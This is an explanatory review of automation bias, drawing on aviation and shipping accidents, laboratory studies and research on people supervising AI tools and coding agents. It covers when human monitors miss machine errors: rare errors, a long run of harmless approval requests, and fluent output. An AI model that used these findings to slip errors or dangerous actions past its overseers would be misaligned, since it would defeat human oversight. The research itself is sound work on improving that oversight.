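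Hiring fewer juniors today could also leave firms with fewer experts years later. Gan bases this prediction on the assumption that people learn to evaluate work partly by doing it when they are junior. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert reviewer, 3% of reviewers leave each year, and a profession halves its intake of juniors. The number of experts wouldn't change for the first ten years. After another ten, it would be only about 13% lower, but still falling toward half its original level. Restoring the intake then would have no effect on the number of experts for another ten years. Gan has not tested this prediction, and AI could change how people acquire expertise or how much of it reviewers need.

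## What did aviation and other fields learn about people who monitor automation?

Researchers have decades of experience with people who supervise machines in factories, aircraft and ships. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this arrangement often works badly. Designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. The operators then have to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong, and they are badly placed to do either.

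An operator who runs a plant by hand knows what the process has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. Someone who has only watched the machine lacks this knowledge and may also be out of practice, yet has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

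Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

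Even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable overall. If a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should count when it and the operator disagree. Bainbridge also described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision and also had to check the computer. People who check documents have more time than chemical plant operators, but they may also have to judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

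### Omission and commission errors

Psychologists divide automation bias into omission errors, when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, when a person follows the system's wrong advice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error among students in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that alerted them to important events, while others had only the gauges. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were always right and showed that the instruction was wrong.

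*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not cure complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Organisations therefore can't assume that telling people to be careful, or adding a second person, will solve the problem.

### How well do people catch a machine's failures?

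*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. A technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be its main experiment in more detail.

Volunteers did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also had to watch four engine gauges, though an automated system did most of this for them. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

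The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten minutes. The system always caught 14 of them for one group of volunteers and nine for another. For a third group, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Volunteers caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant.

| System's reliability | Faults left to the volunteer per 10 minutes | Share the volunteer caught | Faults nobody caught |
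|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 33% | 1.3 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 33% | 4.7 |
| Alternating between the two | 4.5 on average | 82% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the 33% to both constant groups, which did not differ significantly. It suggests that volunteers with the alternating system let fewer faults through than those with the constant 87.5% system, even though the alternating system itself missed more than twice as many. The 1992 report also found that person and machine together did better when the machine's reliability varied.

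In a second experiment, volunteers monitored only the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. Hard-to-read gauges therefore don't explain why the volunteers with three tasks missed failures.

One explanation is that people move their attention to other work when a machine seems to have a task under control. The researchers encouraged this by telling volunteers to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, though they also said that the automation was imperfect and that volunteers had to supervise it. But the instructions can't explain the gap between 82% and 33%, because everyone received the same ones.

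One finding in the 1992 report fits the attention account less well. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability did no better than the others at the joystick and fuel-tank tasks, though they might have if they had moved their attention there. The extra attention may have brought little benefit, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement, especially since fuel scores varied greatly between people in a companion experiment.

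The researchers proposed that people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first use it, and have no reason to reconsider if it always behaves the same way. In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working completely. Volunteers used to constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other volunteers.

The good result with a single task doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, because volunteers had at least two failures to find every ten minutes in sessions of only half an hour, while a real control room may go months without a serious fault. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to real conditions. The automation failed only once, and about half of the people doing several tasks noticed. The exact share is uncertain because each person provided only one yes-or-no result, but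 a check that misses a rare failure about half the time is a weak safeguard.

### Do people watch reliable machines less?

In the 1992 report, people monitored a system that caught 56% of faults no better than they monitored one that caught 88%. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) tested a wider range of reliability and found that people caught a smaller share of failures as the automation became more reliable. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found that people caught more failures if they knew in which situations the automation was less reliable. Knowing a machine's weak points can apparently reduce the complacency that its good record creates.

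A better machine can reduce the number of uncaught errors even if people monitor it less carefully. Suppose a machine makes errors in 10% of its outputs and people miss one error in five, so two errors per hundred outputs go uncaught. If the error rate falls to 2% and people stop checking altogether, two per hundred still go uncaught. If people catch any of the errors, fewer go uncaught than before.

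This calculation assumes that the person only monitors. A person who could do the task well without help may do worse with a poor aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared studies of people working with and without imperfect aids, and estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to improve performance. Below that, people did better with no aid. The people in these studies could see all the original information and knew that the aid made mistakes, so in principle they could have ignored it.

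The 70% figure is less precise than it looks. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. It put the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right half the time could be either harmful or useful.

The result also depends on how researchers count correct answers. Rein and colleagues applied their threshold to a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool easily met the threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a correct answer, and clearly failed when they counted none of those pairs. In the earlier example of an alarm for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 readings, ten of every eleven alarms were false, even though the system classified about 99% of all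 readings correctly. Controllers who must respond to each warning would probably care more about the false alarms than about overall accuracy.

People may also fail to notice when a system gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment with 60 people in which an aid's reliability started at 75% or 90% and then stayed the same or fell by five or ten percentage points without warning. Such drops are hard to spot even for someone who counts every error. Over 20 decisions, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors on average and one that is right 85% of the time makes three, a difference that chance alone often produces.

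### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can do more or less of a task. It might highlight nearby aircraft on a display, recommend that the pilot climb, or carry out the climb itself. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares more extensive automation to a taller tree, which falls harder. The more of a task automation does, the more it should improve performance while it works, and the more performance should suffer when it fails.

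In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse after a failure. The average rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure. These drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

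An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, described by Wickens, shows why that step might matter. One group steered the arm without help, a second steered it along an orange line that showed the best path, and a third let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice and six trials without a fault, wrong coordinates on the seventh trial sent the line towards a table. People with the autopilot had done best while it worked but did worst when it failed. Those who steered along the line themselves got some of the benefit with hardly any of the drawback, probably because they still had to watch where the arm was going.

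In another experiment, a clearer display helped people cope when an automated aid failed. The 48 participants, who had experience of air traffic control, used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a conflict with another aircraft. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes, which made the bad advice easier to recognise, and they handled this first failure much better than the others.

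In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that the lumberjack pattern applies to real work. They tested expert operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator, where a computer system helped carry out procedures. With more automation, the operators handled faults no worse and, by the researchers' measure, understood the situation better.

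Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, and that the automation, which was still working as intended, could well help people deal with it. They add that the study had only eight crews in each condition and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion.

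The objection about the valve is strong because the disputed claim concerns failures of the automation itself. However, Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included few real operators in realistic settings. The pattern is fairly well established in laboratories, but its size in real workplaces is unknown.

### How did the *Royal Majesty* run aground?

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, mentioned earlier as an example of misuse, left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1997) found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within an hour of departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading but doesn't correct for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver signalled the change with a brief alarm and small letters on its display, but nobody noticed.

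The autopilot kept steering by the GPS position because it didn't detect that the receiver had changed mode. Officers marked the GPS position on a chart every hour, and each time it was on the ship's planned route. A separate radio navigation system on board could have revealed the error, but the officers did not regularly compare its readings with the GPS.

On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. A buoy appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. Glare from the sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was the one he expected. It marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance.

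The next officer on watch did not see the second buoy on the route, but told the captain that he had. Lookouts then reported unexpected lights, and later blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows, but the officer did not change course. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the GPS placed it. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million. Lee and See write that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, but the safety board's timeline shows about 34.

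The officers made dozens of checks during the voyage, but most of them couldn't have exposed the error. The hourly positions came from the same faulty GPS data used to steer the ship, so they always agreed with it. The buoys and the water were independent evidence, but the officers either interpreted them to fit the GPS position or disregarded them.

### Why did nobody notice that Eastern 401 was descending?

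On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami at night when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (1973), the crew broke off the landing and climbed to 2,000 feet, where the captain had the first officer engage the autopilot. The two pilots then tried to remove and refit the light, while the flight engineer went below to look at the nose wheel.

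Somebody probably bumped a control column, which switched off the function that held the aircraft's altitude. The aircraft began to descend so gradually that the crew didn't feel it. A half-second chime sounded when it was 250 feet too low, but nobody reacted. An air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar display but asked only how things were going. The crew replied that all was well. Seconds before the crash, the first officer said they had done something to the altitude and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The captain asked what was happening.

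The aircraft hit the Everglades and about 100 of the 176 people on board died. The nose wheel had been down all along, and the light's two bulbs had burned out. The board found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, because the problem with the light had distracted them.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) uses this accident to illustrate a wider pattern. Jones and Endsley had examined 143 incidents in a US database of safety reports from pilots and others in aviation. The most common error was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation was a separate and less frequent category. Pilots may find it easier to say they were busy than to say they trusted the autopilot too much. Still, the reports are consistent with the laboratory finding that people miss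 failures mainly when they have other things to do.

### Do drivers stop watching the road?

De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested twenty people in a simulator of an automated highway, where the cars steered and kept their distance automatically. When the automation failed to respond to an emergency, only half of them took over. Molloy and Parasuraman found a similar result when the automation in their experiment failed once, although De Waard's drivers had no other task to distract them. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may react less urgently than they would on a road.

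Partial automation in cars now on sale controls speed and steering but requires the driver to keep watching. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, filmed 20 volunteers who used cars with such features for about a month. At first, drivers whose cars controlled both speed and steering behaved much as they did when driving by hand. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

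A short test would have missed this change, because the drivers needed time to become comfortable with the system. But a study of 20 drivers is too small to show whether the change leads to more crashes. Elsewhere, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*). Differences in how long drivers had used the system might explain some of the disagreement.

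### Is complacency a cause or just a label?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything, and an early experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) failed to find it. Their volunteers watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, some with an aid that warned of conflicts. The aid failed twice, and the volunteers who had it detected the conflicts about as well as those who worked without it. The usual explanation is that the volunteers had only one task, which fits the good single-task results in the 1993 study. Parasuraman and colleagues knew of this null result when they designed their experiments, so they used their multi-task test to find out when complacency occurs.

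More fundamentally, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue in *Human Factors and Folk Models* that "complacency" is a folk label that replaces one vague expression with another. An investigator may conclude that a crew was complacent because it missed a warning, when the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency. This explanation can't be disproved, and it may end the investigation before anyone asks why the warning was so easy to miss. On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, blaming complacent officers would draw attention away from an autopilot that couldn't distinguish a satellite position from an estimate.

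The objection works well against definitions based on attitude. The US aviation reporting system defines complacency as a kind of "self-satisfaction", which nobody can observe in a crew after an accident. Questionnaires don't fully solve the problem. Gawron describes a study of 40 students by Prinzel and colleagues, in which those who scored high on a scale of "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring an automated system, but also worse at a manual joystick task. Scores on the scale correlated strongly (0.71) with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the scale may partly measure how attentive people are in general.

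Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can define complacency by behaviour and test predictions about it. One such prediction, which could have turned out false, was that people would miss more failures when an automated system's reliability was constant than when it varied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) gives this reply some support. Its computer model of a person's performance reproduces the basic effect, along with the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the person. The model cannot feel self-satisfied, so complacent behaviour may not require a complacent attitude.

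Even a behavioural definition needs a standard for how much monitoring is enough. Moray and Inagaki (2000) point out that a missed failure doesn't prove someone monitored too little. In the 1993 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. A person who looked at the gauges once every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, close to the 33% that volunteers caught when the automation's reliability was constant. If the other two tasks needed attention the rest of the time, checking the gauges that often might have been sensible.

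The other volunteers provide the best evidence against that defence. They caught 82% of the failures and did about as well at the joystick and fuel tasks, so it seems people could have monitored better without doing much worse at those tasks. It is therefore reasonable to say that people in the constant groups monitored too little. Investigators can't justify the same conclusion about a crew after an accident unless they can show how often the crew should have looked and what else needed their attention.

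### Has automation made flying safer anyway?

Wickens assumes that automation improves safety, remarking that people wouldn't use it otherwise. This is a weak argument, since airlines also use automation to save fuel and fly with smaller crews. Aviation's safety record is better evidence. In *Airline Safety*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The number of passengers grew by much less, so total deaths also fell.

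Cockpits became more automated during the same period, but engines also became more reliable, weather forecasts improved, and crews were trained to question each other's decisions. Accident rates published by Airbus show that jets with computerised flight management have had far fewer fatal accidents per flight than earlier jets. The rate is lower still for the latest generation, in which computers also limit dangerous manoeuvres. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their automation. So the record shows that flying became much safer as automation increased, but not how much of the improvement automation caused.

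Some of the clearest gains probably came from devices that monitor the pilots. In the mid-1970s, US regulators began to require large airliners to carry ground-proximity warning systems, and accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground became much rarer. A loud, specific warning would have given the crew of Eastern 401 a better chance than the half-second chime they got.

Airlines also had help that many other users of automation lack. Independent investigators examine serious accidents and publish the causes, regulators can order changes to aircraft and training, and two pilots share the monitoring. Crashes are also hard to overlook, whereas an office that acts on a wrong figure may never discover the error, and so may have no reason to improve the tool or how staff check its output.

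## Do people check AI output less carefully as it gets better?

The most direct way to find out is to give people AI tools of different quality and compare how the people work. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) did this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. Recruiters had to pick the applicants whose mathematical ability was above a threshold, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so every decision had a right answer.

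Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The algorithms predicted test scores and were not language models. The recruiters knew how accurate their algorithm was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback after each one. They had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure their effort as well as their time.

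Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, opened more of it and followed the AI's recommendations less often than those with the 85% AI. They also made slightly better decisions. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results by giving its staff a worse tool.

The paper explains this with a model in which a person can accept the AI's recommendation or make an effort to find the right answer. People make the effort only when the AI leaves them unsure. A more precise AI does so less often, so a larger share of its remaining errors go uncaught. In the model, decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the person does all the work, or if the AI never errs, and worse in between. But the model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, while recruiters without AI were right only about 72% of the time.

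Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right in 75.4% of cases when the AI was 75% accurate and in 74.4% when it was 85% accurate. That difference was not statistically significant. The two groups differed significantly only on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled at least 12% of its correct recommendations. They trusted the AI too little in those cases, even if they checked too little in others. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people put in less effort with a better tool than that they make worse decisions with it. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to show the same, and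 notes that the instructions also differed in wording, describing the better AI as making "a few" mistakes and the worse one as making "some".

Lijo tested the effect of a tool's reputation separately from its real quality, using an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer checked briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. People may react differently, but the result shows that a good reputation alone can reduce checking.

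### How many planted errors do people catch?

Researchers can measure how well people detect AI errors by putting errors into the output. In an experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

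| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. A clinic would also probably not keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

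Doctors also have trouble with faulty advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

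Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Only half of their cases included a faulty recommendation, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

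The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than without AI.

People who review documents do little better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They were about as likely to notice a missing statement as a false one.

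*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to more minor problems but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they used the usual list of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

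These experiments show that people miss many AI errors, but none of them compared a better AI with a worse one, so they don't show whether people miss more as the tools improve.

### Does expertise help?

People who know the subject are usually less swayed by wrong AI suggestions. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate an image correctly despite a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases, and those with more training had 0.09 times the odds of showing automation bias. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

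Part of the benefit may be that experts can check an answer more easily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. A course on AI doesn't make an unfamiliar diagnosis easier to verify, which may be why 20 hours of training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan.

Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with an AI that was 75% accurate, but worse with AIs that were 85% accurate or always right. The experienced recruiters relied more on their own judgement in every group, which helped only when the AI was wrong fairly often.

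Doctors can sometimes catch more errors when they are shown where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). All the physicians were free to examine every recommendation closely, so they could probably have found at least some of the errors they missed. The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped.

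### Do experienced users check less, or choose better when to look?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

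Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step in advance to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

The same figures are compatible with less careful supervision. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing one. After switching to automatic approval, they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they paid less attention. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between different groups of people, since many who found the agent unreliable may have given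 up long before their 750th session.

Anthropic also found that, among actions by agents built on its models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Complex work isn't always risky, but it gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so the finding fits poorly with the idea that people save their attention for the work that needs it most.

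Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) support both interpretations. Some users deliberately matched their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Others became less careful without noticing. One noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". The researchers found no single behaviour that reliably distinguished good oversight from bad, so usage logs alone are unlikely to settle the question.

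Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with one routine permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The agent hadn't improved in the meantime, so a long run of harmless requests was apparently enough to make people less careful.

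The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic published the result to promote an automated check that has since replaced manual approval as the default for most customers. But its data show a similar habit among real users, who approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably safe.

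Real users are much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. This is some of the better evidence that people choose sensibly when to check, because correcting a plan can prevent many bad actions at once. Reviewing plans offers less protection against a dangerous command that appears halfway through a good plan.

### Why are rare errors easy to miss?

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it than people who search for something common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in tasks including radiology and airport baggage screening. It matters for AI because a better tool makes fewer errors, so people checking its output may miss a larger share of them.

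*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

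The false alarms suggest that boredom isn't the whole explanation. People also demand more evidence before they report something they think is unlikely. The signal detection approach that Woods suggested for checkers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each output gives the checker an impression of how suspicious it is, and wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average by two standard deviations. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, a checker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should reject an output when its suspiciousness exceeds that of the average correct output by

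1 + ½ × ln((1 − *e*) / *e*) standard deviations

| Share of outputs wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors missed per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 5.4 |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 1.7 |

This checker is equally attentive in every row, yet the detection rate falls from 84% to 17%. The number of missed errors also falls, because errors become rare faster than the checker becomes lenient. These figures assume that a missed error is as bad as a wrongly rejected output. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best detection rate is 84% when 10% of outputs are wrong and 56% when 2% are.

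Adding more checkers doesn't always help. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed a larger share of the rare cancerous cells than one student did. If each person misses more than half of the targets, the majority will usually miss them too. Feedback helped more. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, and practice images that gave immediate feedback were mixed in with the real work. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when only 20% were.

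Motivation may also decline as errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. For example, if a firm pays a checker $1 for each error found, careful checking earns up to 10 cents per output when 10% are wrong but only 2 cents when 2% are. To keep the same incentive, the firm would have to pay $5 per error.

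### How does language-model output differ from a cockpit alarm?

An alarm gives one kind of signal about one condition, and a pilot who doubts it can check the instrument behind it. A language model might write both legal summaries and spreadsheet formulas, and a user who has learned how well it does one may know little about how well it does the other.

As AI tools improve, their errors also become harder to notice. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay without new data, Stein points out that users may not realise even afterwards that anything went wrong. A polished answer can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it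 passed its tests.

An AI model's uneven performance might keep users alert if they notice its mistakes. Parasuraman's volunteers caught far more failures when their automation's reliability varied, but they could see a pointer drift on a gauge. If users never discover a model's mistakes, it will seem constantly reliable to them however much its performance varies.

Even users who notice every mistake are slow to learn how often a good tool errs. A tool that errs 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of producing 50 correct outputs in a row, so its users will soon find out that it needs checking. The chance is 36% for a tool that errs 2% of the time and 90% for one that errs 0.2% of the time. After 50 correct outputs, a user can't easily tell which of these two error rates a tool has.

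These differences make it plausible that people over-rely more on language models than on alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a reasonable concern but found no study that tested it directly. One advantage of language models over alarms is that users can ask them for sources or an explanation. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

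### When can AI help without making people miss more?

How much people over-rely on an AI seems to depend a great deal on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI fact-checking assistant on examples where the AI was not very confident. The versions that caused over-reliance helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found worked better. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own judgement was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

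*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Help based on the AI's top two answers improved people's accuracy overall. It raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but made no clear difference when the AI was wrong, which is when an independent check is most valuable. Participants who saw the AI's output adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

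The best-known example of AI reducing human work without a loss of detection is in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the system first estimated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read those with the highest risk. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which earlier readings had missed, were no more common with AI than without it.

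The trial's design probably explains much of its success. The AI mainly selected which examinations needed more attention, and at least one radiologist still looked at every one. Sorting by risk also concentrated the cancers in a smaller group, where the prevalence effect should be weaker. Swedish screening already used two readers for every examination, which left room to save work on easy cases.

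MASAI doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI did together, not how often radiologists noticed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists might have misread more mammograms than they would have alone, but still found more cancers overall because the AI was usually right.

### How much less careful would people have to become to cancel the gain?

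Suppose a tool makes errors in 10% of its outputs, and people check every output and catch 90% of the errors, so one error per 100 outputs gets through. Then the tool's error rate falls to 2%, and people become less careful and catch a smaller share of the errors.

| Error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.8 |
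| 2% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 0% | 2.0 |

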